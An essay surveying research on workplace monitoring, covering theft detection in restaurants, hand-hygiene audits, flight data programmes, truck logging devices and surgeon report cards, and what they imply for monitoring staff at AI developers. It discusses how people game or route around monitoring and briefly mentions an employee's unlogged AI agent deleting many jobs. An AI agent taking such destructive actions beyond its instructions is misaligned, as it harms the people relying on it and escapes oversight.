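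The vendor's team travelled from region to region to install the software, so restaurants received it at different times for reasons unrelated to how much theft they had. Pierce and colleagues could therefore make a fair comparison between the change at each restaurant and the change over the same weeks at restaurants still waiting for the software. They could also look for the same kinds of theft in till data from before the installation.

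Theft of the kinds the software could identify fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, perhaps because servers gradually learned, from their managers or each other, that someone was now reading the reports.

Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7%, far more than the theft in the reports. Servers may have been stealing much more than the software could identify. They may also have worked harder to replace the lost income through tips, which make up a large part of their pay. Tips rose slightly as a share of the bill, which suggests at least some of the extra revenue came from better service.

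Most of the change came from people who stayed in their jobs. Servers with a record of theft left at a higher rate than others, but rarely within two weeks of a report about them, so managers were probably not firing them. In the published version, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) conclude that misconduct depends on how a company is managed as well as on its employees' ethics.

Some servers may have switched to ways of stealing that the software did not recognise. Most probably did not, because revenue rose, and money stolen in a new way would still have been missing from the till.

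Restaurant servers also have an honest way to replace money they can no longer steal, because they can sell more drinks and earn more tips. An AI researcher who wants to warn the public about a model, or take a secret to a competitor, can't achieve that by working harder. The restaurant results are therefore better evidence that staff at AI developers will stop doing what a monitor reliably catches than that they will put the effort into something useful.

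### Hiding good work

People also hide conduct that would benefit the employer. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in southern China. Managers could see across each factory floor, and the colour of a worker's hat showed her role. Bernstein placed three students on the production lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

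The students saw workers hide their work from observers, using codes and other tricks that took extra effort. Some of the hidden work was useful, such as small experiments with better ways of working. A worker who openly used an unofficial method risked having to explain it, even if the method was faster.

Bernstein then ran a five-month field experiment in which the factory screened some lines from view. Performance on those lines improved and stayed higher. The factory still counted what each line produced, but the workers had gained some privacy, as a group, in how they produced it.

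This finding is about visibility on a factory floor, which differs from a stored log in several ways. A manager looking across a room sees only what is happening at the time, while a log lets her review an odd choice months later. But being logged doesn't make anyone type more slowly, and a log is easier to forget than a supervisor ten metres away.

The worry that monitoring discourages experimentation still seems likely to apply at AI developers. *The Transparency Trap* (Harvard Business Review, 2014) describes Bernstein's wider finding that employees who feel exposed hide whatever departs from the norm and sometimes stop trying new things. Researchers spend much of their time on ideas that look foolish until they work. Logging every draft and failed attempt might discourage this work, but logging who opened the model weights would hardly affect it.

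Managers can take part in the hiding too. Bernstein recounts a case from 1959 in which superiors ordered managers to carry out surprise inspections. The managers telephoned ahead with the starting point, time and route, so that each inspection would only appear to be a surprise.

### When monitoring backfires

The studies conflict less than they appear to because they measured different conduct under different kinds of monitoring. Restaurant Guard looked for a few specific acts, linked each one to a named server and reported the results to her manager every week. Thiel and colleagues told participants in their experiment only that they would be under surveillance. It is hard to see why participants would have cheated more if they had been sure that the surveillance would expose cheating and that they would be penalized for it. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a specific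 act when a swift penalty follows, as with shop workers who know they will lose their jobs if a camera catches them stealing.

Pierce and colleagues describe a server's choice with a model that includes both a chance of punishment and a moral cost of stealing. A simplified version shows how monitoring can make conduct worse. Let *g* be what a person gains by breaking a rule, *p* the chance of getting caught, *s* the penalty if she is, and *m* the inner cost of doing something she thinks wrong. She breaks the rule if:

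*g* > *p* × *s* + *m*

The economics of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, focuses on the chance of getting caught and the severity of the penalty. More monitoring raises the chance of getting caught, so fewer people should break the rules. But in 1993 the economist Bruno Frey argued that monitoring signals distrust and can weaken an employee's willingness to do her part, an effect known as crowding out. If that willingness falls far enough, the added risk of getting caught will not make up for it.

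In the following example the gain is always 100 and the penalty 1,000. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | *p* | *m* | *p* × *s* + *m* | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no monitoring | 0.02 | 90 | 110 | Complies |
| Weak monitoring | 0.06 | 30 | 90 | Breaks the rule |
| Strong monitoring | 0.12 | 30 | 150 | Complies |

Weak monitoring triples her chance of getting caught but still makes a breach worthwhile, because it adds 40 to the expected penalty and takes 60 off the inner cost. In general, monitoring makes a breach more tempting whenever the inner cost falls by more than the expected penalty rises. A 1% chance of getting caught would have been enough to deter her with *m* at 90, but it takes 7% with *m* at 30.

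Strong monitoring restores compliance only on the systems it covers. Suppose the same person does some of her work on a system that nobody monitors, so that *p* there is still 0.02, and her inner cost has fallen to 30 on every system. The total on the unmonitored system is then 50, which is less than the gain of 100, so she breaks the rule there, although she would have complied before the monitoring began. An employer that looked only at the monitored system would conclude that the monitoring had succeeded.

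An employer can also try to protect *m*, the employee's inner reluctance to break the rules. If weak monitoring came with fair treatment and reduced *m* only to 70, the total would be 130 and she would comply. This could explain the effect of fairness in Thiel and colleagues' experiment. If the problem is resentment, monitoring instead raises *g*, because getting back at the employer becomes part of the reward. Fair treatment would then limit the rise in *g*.

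The *p* that matters for deterrence is the employee's own estimate of her chance of getting caught, so even an excellent detector will deter nobody if staff think no one looks at the results.

None of these studies measured the perceived chance of detection, the penalty and the inner cost together. The model shows how all the results could be true at once, but nobody can yet use it to calculate how much monitoring is enough. A dip, where a little monitoring is worse than none, is only a plausible reading of the evidence, because the restaurants introduced specific detection without first trying weaker monitoring, and Thiel and colleagues did not compare weaker with stronger surveillance.

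Under the model, a single monitoring system at an AI developer could deter one act and encourage another. An alert resembles the restaurant software if it fires whenever someone copies model weights and staff know that a person will investigate. A general notice that the company may review anything employees do resembles the experiment, at least for conduct that no detector looks for.

The effect of monitoring also depends on whose behaviour the company wants to change. Most employees are somewhat reluctant to misbehave even when nobody is watching, and clumsy monitoring could weaken that reluctance and make many of them slightly less careful. A spy who joined the company to steal has little or no such reluctance to weaken. But if he expects to gain 10,000 from the theft and faces a penalty of 1,000, even certain detection would not deter him, so the company would have to make the theft impossible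 or stop it in progress.

The model assumes that employees weigh gains against penalties, so it does not account for mistakes. Someone who accidentally pastes confidential code into the wrong window has not made that calculation, and a higher chance of getting caught may only make her more nervous. A record of the mistake could still help her if someone shows her what she did and she is willing to listen.

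## When do professionals accept being audited?

Hospitals have audited doctors' work for decades, and randomised trials show that this usually improves it a little. Siegel and colleagues found that feedback from a monitoring system was associated with more stress and lower satisfaction. Both results can be true, because the trials measured what doctors did rather than how they felt, and a doctor may well change her prescribing because of an audit she resents.

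Aviation offers better evidence on acceptance, because US airlines and pilots could refuse to take part and bargained over the terms. Some joined a voluntary programme that recorded ordinary flights, then said they would continue only if the regulator gave up most of its power to use the data to punish them.

### What clinical audit achieves

*Audit and feedback*, by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, is the largest review of clinical audit. The Cochrane Library, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine, released it in March 2025. The review covers 292 randomized trials of audit and feedback for health professionals. The trials most often concerned prescribing drugs or ordering tests, and in four out of five the recipients were doctors. The 2026 edition has the same main figures and still covers trials only up to June 2020.

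In 177 of the studies, researchers compared professionals who got feedback with others who did not, and recorded whether each patient received the recommended care. The median gain across 558 comparisons was 2.7 percentage points. Ivers and colleagues also calculated a weighted mean gain of 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.2.

The median and the weighted mean differ partly because the gains were uneven. A quarter of the practices improved by 8.6 points or more, while another quarter did not improve or got worse. A few large gains raise a mean without changing the median. For example, five results of 0, 1, 3, 8 and 20 have a median of 3 and a mean of 6.4. The weighted mean also gives larger trials more weight and accounts for some trials measuring many practices at once.

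If a doctor follows a guideline with 60 of every 100 patients, an audit with the median effect would raise that to about 63, and one with the mean effect to about 66. The median is the better guess for one audit picked at random, while the mean is a better guide to the total gain across many patients.

Doctors improved more when the feedback described their own practice rather than their team's, and when a local colleague they already knew was involved. They also improved more when they were compared with the best performers, but not when they were compared with the average of all peers. That makes sense, since a doctor who learns that she is slightly above average has little reason to change. An action plan with specific advice helped too, but having the doctor help write it made no clear difference.

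Repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains than feedback given once, contrary to what the reviewers expected. Doctors may stop reading a report that arrives every month. Researchers may also have chosen repeated feedback for the problems that were hardest to fix, in which case the repetition did no harm. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall effect because most are between different trials, and nobody assigned the features of the feedback at random.

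Even the overall effect is not due to audit alone. In more than half of the groups studied, the professionals also received education, and some received reminders. Gains were larger where professionals received more of these extras, and also where their practice had been poor to begin with. Ivers and colleagues judged 39% of the studies to be at high risk of bias and rated the certainty of the main result as moderate.

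These trials mostly tested supportive audits of professionals who were presumably trying to do their jobs well. They show that a doctor who orders too many scans will often order fewer once she sees how she compares with her best colleagues, but not whether an audit would catch a doctor who sells prescriptions. That doctor already knows her prescribing is unusual, so a chart confirming it gives her no reason to stop unless somebody else reads it.

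### Monitoring that fades

Feedback on prescribing usually arrives weeks after the event, but some hospitals have monitored each caregiver's hand-washing as it happens. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) followed 71 units in 42 American hospitals where caregivers wore radio-tagged badges that registered each time they used a sanitiser dispenser. The data came from the company that sells the system and covered more than 20 million occasions when a caregiver was supposed to clean their hands.

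The hospital units switched on the hand-washing monitoring system at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends, such as a public campaign for cleaner hands. Compliance rose sharply once monitoring began. Workers without a badge did not change their habits, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*.

Compliance kept rising until about the twentieth month, then slowly declined. After three years it was back to its first-month level, still well above the baseline. The researchers calculated that at this pace the gain would take ten years to disappear. A one-year study would have found only the rise, and most studies of workplace monitoring are much shorter.

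The badges helped more in units with stronger hand-washing norms. In the clinical trials, by contrast, feedback helped most where practice was poor. This may be because people learn something new from feedback, whereas everyone in a hospital already knows about hand-washing. A badge may matter more to people whose colleagues already care whether they wash their hands.

After nine units stopped monitoring individuals, their hand-washing compliance fell below its level before the badges were introduced. This looks like crowding out, in which monitoring weakens people's own motivation to comply. Dai favoured that explanation in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, but said the team had no data on the underlying psychology.

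There are other explanations. The researchers did not choose the nine units at random, and a hospital that drops a monitoring system may have lost interest in hand-washing or have money troubles that affect the ward in other ways. Staff may also have concluded from the decision that managers no longer cared. Whichever explanation is right, an employer that tries monitoring and then stops should not assume that staff will go back to behaving as they did before.

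### What staff do when the observer leaves

Many hospitals still check hand hygiene by sending a person to watch. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) compared what open and hidden observers saw in one Taiwanese hospital over the same 15 months. The Hawthorne effect is the change in people's behaviour when they know someone is watching. The open observers were mostly nurses. The hidden ones were mostly medical students on rotation, who memorised a short code for each event and wrote it down later.

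The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, place and time of day. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of occasions in front of an open observer and on 55% in front of a hidden one. The rate for nurses was 84% with open observers and 54% with hidden ones, while for physicians it was 68% and 57%. A hospital that relied on open audits would therefore have directed its training at physicians, although nurses cleaned their hands slightly less often when the observer was hidden.

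Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, measured the same gap in a German intensive care unit, using dispensers that recorded every use. A student who observed openly on ten mornings saw staff follow the rules 70% of the time. The researchers put the true rate at about 53%, but their own counts suggest about 47%, since staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour on observed mornings and 2.6 times on others, a third less. Dispenser use returned to its usual level as soon as the student left.

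Compliance also depended on who was watching. A hygiene specialist whom the staff knew well had recorded rates of 80% to 85% in the same unit over the years. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study of an intensive care unit in São Paulo, found a similar gap. Compliance there was about 40% when no human observer was present, roughly 25 to 30 percentage points lower than when one was.

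The German dispensers recorded which room they were used in but not who used them. Staff had worked with them for at least six months, and this constant but anonymous record evidently did not make them behave as they did in front of the student. The American badges recorded named individuals, and the gain lasted for years. The comparison is loose, because the studies were in different countries and the German team did not report how staff had behaved before the new dispensers. But it fits the restaurant study, in which theft fell after software began identifying servers by name to their managers.

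*Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* reports that staff in several hospitals said they quickly recognise the auditors. One infection specialist described a nurse who went into a room to warn colleagues, "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands." The people who ran the audits thought the resulting figures were too high. Clinical staff worried that they were too low, because auditors often failed to see them clean their hands. Since neither group trusted the results, they were a poor basis for feedback, let alone discipline.

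Staff knew what to do, but they did it because they were being observed, not because they accepted the standard behind the audit. An independent check found that they behaved differently when no observer was present.

### Flight data: recording on agreed terms

Airlines record far more about a pilot's work than hospitals record about a nurse's. In flight data monitoring, an airline routinely collects readings from ordinary flights, not only from crashes, and searches them for signs of risk. *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, a binding British rule from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), requires airlines to do this for every aeroplane with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kg. The programme must be non-punitive and protect the sources of the data.

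The CAA's accompanying guidance, *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, describes how. Suppose a captain descends too steeply on final approach but lands safely.

1. A recorder on the aircraft stores the descent, and the airline collects the data. The airline holds them, not the regulator.
2. Software compares the flight with the limits in the aircraft's manual and with the airline's own procedures, and flags the descent.
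3. Staff of the monitoring programme assess the event. Only people whom a written procedure authorises, by position, may see data that identify the crew. Representatives of the pilots take part in the assessment and in deciding what to do.
4. If the programme needs to know why she descended so steeply, an authorised person contacts her and passes on her explanation without her name. This person can be an outside broker whom both management and the pilots accept.
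5. If she needs a briefing or more training, the airline gives it "in a constructive and non-punitive manner".

Management and crew representatives both sign the procedure, which must also define when the captain loses her protection. The CAA limits this to cases of gross negligence or significant continuing safety concerns. If she flew the same steep approach every week despite extra training, the airline could probably remove her protection on the second ground. Guidance from Uganda's regulator, UCAA, similarly provides for a short stage in which a trusted person can identify the crew, under a procedure that both sides agreed before the event.

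The protection has other limits. British crews must report significant incidents themselves, and if the software finds one they did not report, they must do so then. After an accident, the data become part of the investigation and may fall outside the agreement. A pilot therefore cannot use the programme to hide a serious event, but she can expect an ordinary mistake to stay out of her personnel file.

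### How the pilots got their terms

These programmes are voluntary in the United States, so their history there shows more clearly what airlines and pilots would accept. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a trial programme in 1995. Airlines and pilots' associations strongly supported it in principle, but they said they would stop taking part unless the FAA wrote protection from enforcement into its regulations, according to the agency's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001).

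In July 2000, the FAA first proposed that it would not use the data for punitive action, such as a fine, but would keep the right to use them for what it called remedial action. Most commenters objected strongly. They said this paragraph destroyed the spirit of the programme and that Congress had already asked for broader protection. In response, the FAA dropped the distinction between punitive and remedial action.

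Under the final rule the FAA may not use data from an approved programme against an airline or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". The airline keeps the records of individual flights and sends the agency only summary statistics, such as how often a type of aircraft descends too fast at a given airport. The FAA can use these summaries to decide where to send its inspectors, and can act on anything the inspectors see for themselves. If an airline ignores a danger that its data reveal, the agency can withdraw its approval of the programme, which ends the protection for future data. A later order, the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), bars public disclosure of the data the agency receives.

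This is stronger evidence than a survey, because the participants could withdraw and said they would. The FAA had good reason to take the threat seriously, since only twelve operators had programmes in 2001, nearly all of them major airlines. But the evidence is not purely about employees, because the airlines also wanted protection from the FAA, which could have used the same data against them.

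The European Union's rules are close to the British ones, and pilots and airlines there seem to reach agreement without much trouble. *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), mentions "very few reported difficulties" with the procedure for protecting crews in more than ten years. That is a regulator's impression of how negotiations went and does not measure what pilots think. Three of the 133 comments on the agency's latest changes came from a pilots' association.

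One commenter told EASA that hiding a crew's identity does not work at a small operator, where everyone involved in operations can see the identified data anyway. EASA replied that even a small operator should restrict access to specific post holders. The same problem would arise at an AI developer. If four people work on a project and only one of them was working at 3 a.m., removing her name from the log would not hide her identity from the other three or their manager.

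EASA has also tried to limit the use of flight data for other purposes. It now recommends that airlines using the data for any purpose outside the monitoring programme still follow procedures that protect the crew's identity. AI developers have the same problem with logs that serve several purposes, and none has yet published a comparable procedure.

Pilots accepted being recorded under an agreement that does not protect deliberate wrongdoing. At an airline this exclusion rarely matters, because nearly everything the programme finds is a mistake or a badly designed procedure. An AI developer that wants to learn from careless prompts or botched experiments could offer its staff similar terms. But insider-threat controls exist to find deliberate acts, which the pilots' agreement leaves unprotected. The aviation record therefore gives little reason to think that staff would welcome a system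 built mainly to catch thieves, however good its procedures.

### Cameras in the operating room

Surgeons have tried to copy the idea. The surgeon Teodor Grantcharov developed the best-known system, the OR Black Box, in Toronto. It combines video and sound from the operating room with readings from the patient's monitors. Software blurs faces and alters voices, and hospitals typically delete the recordings within about a month. The stated aim is to help teams learn from distractions and errors, much as airlines learn from steep approaches.

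Adoption has been slow. By 2024 a few dozen hospitals in North America and Europe had installed the system, a tiny share of those that perform surgery. Operating-room staff have tended to see its value for learning but worry about their privacy and lawsuits. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2024 that staff at some hospitals had turned the cameras around or unplugged them, and that some refused to work in rooms that had them.

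A recorder of this kind resembles flight data monitoring in principle, but several differences may explain why staff resist it. A video shows much more of a person than an aircraft's rate of descent does, including jokes and flashes of temper that have nothing to do with safety. Blurring hides little from colleagues who know who was on shift. Patients can sue, and staff may doubt that a hospital's promise would hold up against a court order. Hospitals also generally do not need staff representatives to sign an agreement before turning the cameras on. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, and a few accounts of unplugged cameras do not show how common obstruction is.

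The obstruction was at least discovered, because a camera facing the wall is easy to notice. An engineer who routes her work around a logging system might leave no obvious sign.

### When outsiders are watching anyway

People judge an employer's record of their conduct partly by what they would face without it. *Working in the Age of Ubiquitous Scrutiny* (Hood, Hood and Garrett, 2026) studied an American police department whose officers wore body cameras while members of the public filmed them on their phones. The officers felt that the department scrutinised them unreasonably, but they also saw the body cameras as protection, because the department's footage could counter a bystander's clip.

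The officers dealt with this by separating the camera from the department's policies on its use, so they could keep objecting to the policies while using the camera for their own ends. As they did, they came to see the whole system as more legitimate. Hood and colleagues conclude that the same monitoring can shift from coercing employees to helping them once outsiders are watching as well.

An earlier study of police cameras, *Uncovering the Mitigating Psychological Response to Monitoring Technologies*, tries to explain why many employees support monitoring that psychologists have long warned against. Part of its explanation is that newer technology often lets employees see the data, whereas researchers had usually assumed that only supervisors could. An officer who can replay her own footage can check a complaint against it before she answers.

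This would apply only partly to AI developers. Nobody films researchers at their desks, and outsiders are unlikely to accuse most employees of anything. But such accusations are more likely than they were, now that companies face lawsuits and subpoenas over what their models do, and an employee may want proof that she gave an agent proper instructions. The Anthropic employee whose unlogged agent deleted a large number of jobs had no such proof. Employees can use a log this way only if they have access to it, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said whether staff can see what its monitors recorded about them.

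The police study covers a single department and relies on what officers said to the researchers and did in front of them. It explains how a change of mind can happen, but not how often.

### Conditions for acceptance

| Condition | Evidence for it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The employer limits punishment in writing and names the exceptions | US airlines and pilots' groups would not continue without this, according to the FAA | Good for pilots, though nobody has compared similar programmes with and without it |
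| Few people can identify the individual | Flight-data procedures in Britain and the EU; the German study in which people accepted monitoring less when managers could see the data | Moderate |
| The person gets useful results back, with advice, through a colleague she knows | Trials pooled by Ivers and colleagues | Fairly good for better practice, but the review did not measure acceptance |
| Staff or their representatives help to set the terms | Signed agreements in aviation; but consultation and works councils made no detectable difference to stress in a German survey | Mixed |
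| Staff can use the record in their own defence | The police department that Hood and colleagues studied | Weak but plausible |
| Staff believe that the record is accurate | Interviews in hospitals where staff doubted the audits | Weak |

Limits on punishment have the best support, partly because the evidence shows what people did when they had a choice. They also make some of the other conditions easier to meet. If a reader cannot discipline staff, they have less to fear from that reader's mistakes and can more safely explain what happened. Publishing results by name, as some health systems do for surgeons, removes much of that protection because the employer no longer controls the consequences.

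The evidence on giving staff a say concerns two outcomes, how smoothly monitoring programmes run and how stressful staff find them. Pilots' representatives sign the procedure, and the programmes run smoothly. Among German blue-collar workers, the link between monitoring and stress was just as strong where they had a strong works council. These findings are consistent, because a pilot can agree to a record and keep to the agreement while still finding it stressful to know that software checks every landing.

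Bargaining power may also explain part of the difference. The American pilots' associations could help end a programme that the FAA wanted, so they had enough influence to change the rule. Staff have much less influence when their employer only asks for comments on a finished policy. Senior AI researchers could probably insist on more, but few have an organisation that could negotiate and sign an agreement for everyone, including contractors.

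## How do people game the record or move off it?

American truck drivers had far less say than pilots over how the government would record their work. Since December 2017 nearly all of them have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the truck's engine and records driving time automatically. Drivers at small firms then broke the limits on working hours much less often, but they also drove less safely, and crashes did not fall.

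People can game a record without lying. A driver who speeds because she can no longer work late is gaming the hours rule, even though she obeys it exactly. The main example of displacement, or moving activity off the record, is bankers who discussed deals on their own phones.

### Why effort shifts

Most jobs have several parts, and an employer can measure only some of them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if the employer attaches rewards or penalties to the measurable parts, employees put more effort into those and less into the rest. An employer that cannot measure something important may therefore do better with weak incentives on what it can measure.

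Federal rules let truck drivers drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and then require at least 10 hours off duty. According to *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020), from the Congressional Research Service, paper logs made violations easy to hide, and drivers paid by the mile had a financial reason to hide them. Some drivers said they could not meet their dispatchers' schedules without breaking these rules.

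Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles a day by driving for 12 hours at an average of 55 miles an hour, but logged only 11 hours. With the device recording her time, she has to stop after 11 hours, or 605 miles at the same speed. About five years after the mandate, FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* put the average rate at $2.34 a mile, so she would lose about $129 a day. She can make up the full amount by averaging 60 miles an hour, which the device does not check for.

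Waiting for a warehouse to load the truck adds to the pressure, because it uses up the driver's 14-hour day and is usually unpaid. The Congressional Research Service cites one estimate that these delays cost the average driver $1,300 to $1,500 a year.

### Truck drivers who made up time

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether drivers did this. They used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. They compared small firms, which had mostly put off buying the devices, with a few very large ones that had used them for years. Anything that affected all trucks in 2018, such as bad weather, should have shown up in both groups.

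In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers report that the most serious hours violations fell by roughly 36% soon after the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate, and by more than half once strict enforcement began in April 2018. Among owner-operators, who run their own trucks independently, 10.6% of inspections found an intentional violation such as a false log before the mandate, compared with 6.0% under strict enforcement. The rate then levelled off, perhaps because inspections are so rare that some drivers still expect to get away with it, which fits the deterrence model.

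Unsafe driving, including speeding and following too closely, rose over the same period. Inspectors recorded an average of 248 violations a week by owner-operators in the first eight months of 2017 and 356 a week in the same months of 2018, an increase of 43%. The increase at large carriers was 6.5%. Walton College puts the increase for single-truck firms at 26%, which is probably the better estimate of the mandate's effect because it comes from the comparison with the control group.

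In 2019, Overdrive's *Study* printed the weekly crash counts from the first version of the research. The "before" column covers almost all of 2017, and the "after" column covers April to August 2018.

| Trucks in the fleet | Crashes a week, before | Crashes a week, after | Change in crashes | Change in unsafe driving violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (owner-operators) | 154 | 160 | +4% | +35% |
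| 2 to 6 | 242 | 247 | +2% | +17.5% |
| 7 to 20 | 254 | 261 | +3% | +11% |
| 21 to 100 | 373 | 369 | −1% | +14% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 374 | 361 | −3% | +6% |
| More than 1,000 | 244 | 240 | −2% | +12% |

If long hours had been a leading cause of crashes, crashes should have fallen most at the smallest fleets, where compliance improved most. Instead, they rose slightly. The size of the rise depends on the months compared. University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports that, compared with the same months of 2017, crashes rose by 11.6% for owner-operators and by 9% for fleets of two to 20 trucks. It also reports a rise in every group except carriers with more than 50,000 trucks, a pattern the weekly counts above do not show. Scott and his co-authors conclude only that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms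 and may have risen.

The industry had several objections. Overdrive pointed out that the study did not control for miles driven or for who caused each crash. The study did adjust for freight volume and the number of registered carriers. But if small firms drove more miles in 2018 for some other reason, their crashes and violations would both have risen without anyone driving worse.

Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. He compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after, so his earlier period already included more than three months of the mandate. His total could also hide a rise among small firms. Bryan attributed the drop to fleets often buying the devices as part of a system that reports each truck's speed to the office, which leads drivers to slow down. If he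 is right, his figures support the idea that people direct their effort according to what is recorded, since drivers whose employers recorded both speed and hours could not speed to make up time without it being recorded. His explanation would not apply to owner-operators, who have no office monitoring them.

*ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022) reports that other critics wanted to count only the crashes that fatigue caused. Andrew Balthrop, who co-wrote the study, replied that those are difficult to measure. There is no test for fatigue like the one for alcohol, and investigators hesitate to list fatigue as a cause because they may have to defend that in court. The mandate may well have prevented some crashes by tired drivers while hurried drivers caused others.

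A trade group for large fleets defended the mandate on different grounds. In *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, Heller and Sanner argued that the mandate was working as intended because its only goal was compliance with the hours rule. That is hard to reconcile with the government's forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

The mandate's effect on safety is still disputed. In FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours*, the association of owner-operators accepts that compliance has improved but says no data show fewer crashes. FreightWaves' *DOT* reports that the US transport department told Congress it could not isolate the effect on safety because the pandemic exemptions and a new hours rule in 2020 had changed too many other things. The best evidence still covers less than nine months under the mandate. It is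 good evidence that safety did not improve quickly, but weaker evidence that it got worse.

Some of the rule-breaking that the devices ended was harmless or even sensible. Alex Scott, the study's lead author, told FreightWaves that a driver should be able to drive another 15 or 30 minutes to reach a safer place to stop. Drivers could make that choice when they kept paper logs, much as the Chinese factory workers in Bernstein's study used better methods when managers could not see them.

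Other operators have falsified the electronic record. Automatic recording makes a record harder to fake only if someone also checks the recording devices. FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers’ ELDs* reports that fleet operators described a shadow market in devices that let companies edit drivers' logs. The regulator had let manufacturers certify their own products, and makers of banned devices could register them again. The regulator has since tightened its checks.

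### Surgeons who turned patients away

Surgeons can improve their recorded results by choosing whom to treat. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons would not look worse for taking difficult cases.

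No adjustment can account perfectly for differences between patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that a surgeon can see things about a patient that the database does not record. Two patients may both be recorded as having diabetes when one has a far more severe case. A surgeon who declines the severe case improves her adjusted rate without operating any better.

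Even a fair risk adjustment leaves a surgeon exposed to bad luck. If she does 100 operations a year and three deaths are expected, one more death raises her death rate by a third. Results for very sick patients are harder to predict, so each such patient is a bigger risk to her reputation.

Turning patients away can also make a whole state look better. Suppose surgeons operate on 80 patients with a 2% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. They should expect 3.6 deaths among the 100 patients, or 3.6%. If they turn away ten of the sicker patients, they should expect 2.6 deaths among 90, or 2.9%. If the risk adjustment misses the difference between the patients, the lower death rate looks like better surgery. The figures don't include the ten patients who went without an operation.

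Dranove and colleagues therefore also studied heart attack patients, whom surgeons had not selected. They used records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 and compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states. Surgeons can decline bypass patients because the operation is usually planned, but a heart attack is an emergency, and the patient is nearly always admitted to hospital whether or not a surgeon would agree to operate.

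After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital spending and days in hospital during the year before surgery, which the researchers used to measure illness, fell by about 4% to 5%. These measures did not fall for heart attack patients. Surgeons in the two states did more bypass operations than before, but the whole increase was among healthier patients.

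After the report cards were published, more of the sicker heart attack patients had another heart attack, and the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by more than two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Deaths among sicker patients rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Publication also did some good, because more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

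*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 66% of New York's heart surgeons said that publishing patient deaths affected which risks they took. They would be less likely to do a bypass on a high-risk patient than to repair a torn aorta in someone at equal risk. The state published deaths after bypasses but not after aortic repairs.

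Serious evidence also points the other way. New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, among the best surgeons as well as the worst. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass*, found no sign that elderly New Yorkers had lost access to surgery. If surgeons had been refusing them, more should have gone to other states, but the share who did fell from 12.5% to 11.3% between 1987 and 1992, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*.

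The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both are consistent with an increase in total surgery, and a count of operations cannot show whether they went to different people. Peterson and colleagues' data also end in 1992, the year New York began to name surgeons, which gave them more reason to be careful. The studies differ on whether New York's bypass patients were becoming sicker, probably because they used different measures of illness. On balance, the evidence suggests both some avoidance of very sick patients and a real improvement in care, but nobody has settled how much each contributed to the fall in deaths.

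The surgeons seem to have responded to what they feared the published figures would show, and they may have overestimated the danger to their ratings. In the programme's early years, New York hospitals that took the highest-risk patients often had the lowest adjusted death rates. The adjustment may have protected them well, or the hospitals willing to take such patients may simply have been better.

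Later work has mostly confirmed the concern. Leivaditis and colleagues call risk aversion the most consistently documented unintended consequence of publication, though they also credit publication with modest improvements in care. Their narrative review did not formally assess the quality of each study.

Doctors also avoided risky cases in angioplasty, a less invasive way to open a blocked artery. Among heart attack patients in shock or cardiac arrest, the odds of getting angioplasty were 42% lower in New York and Massachusetts, which published the results of the procedure, than in other states, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Some of those patients may have been beyond help, so a lower rate does not always mean worse care.

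New York changed the measure in 2006 to exclude patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly cannot pump enough blood (Cardiovascular Business, *Public reporting of PCI may dissuade physicians from treating high-risk patients*). Leivaditis and colleagues say doctors avoided such cases less often after changes of this kind. An employer can likewise exclude from any score the work it most wants people to attempt.

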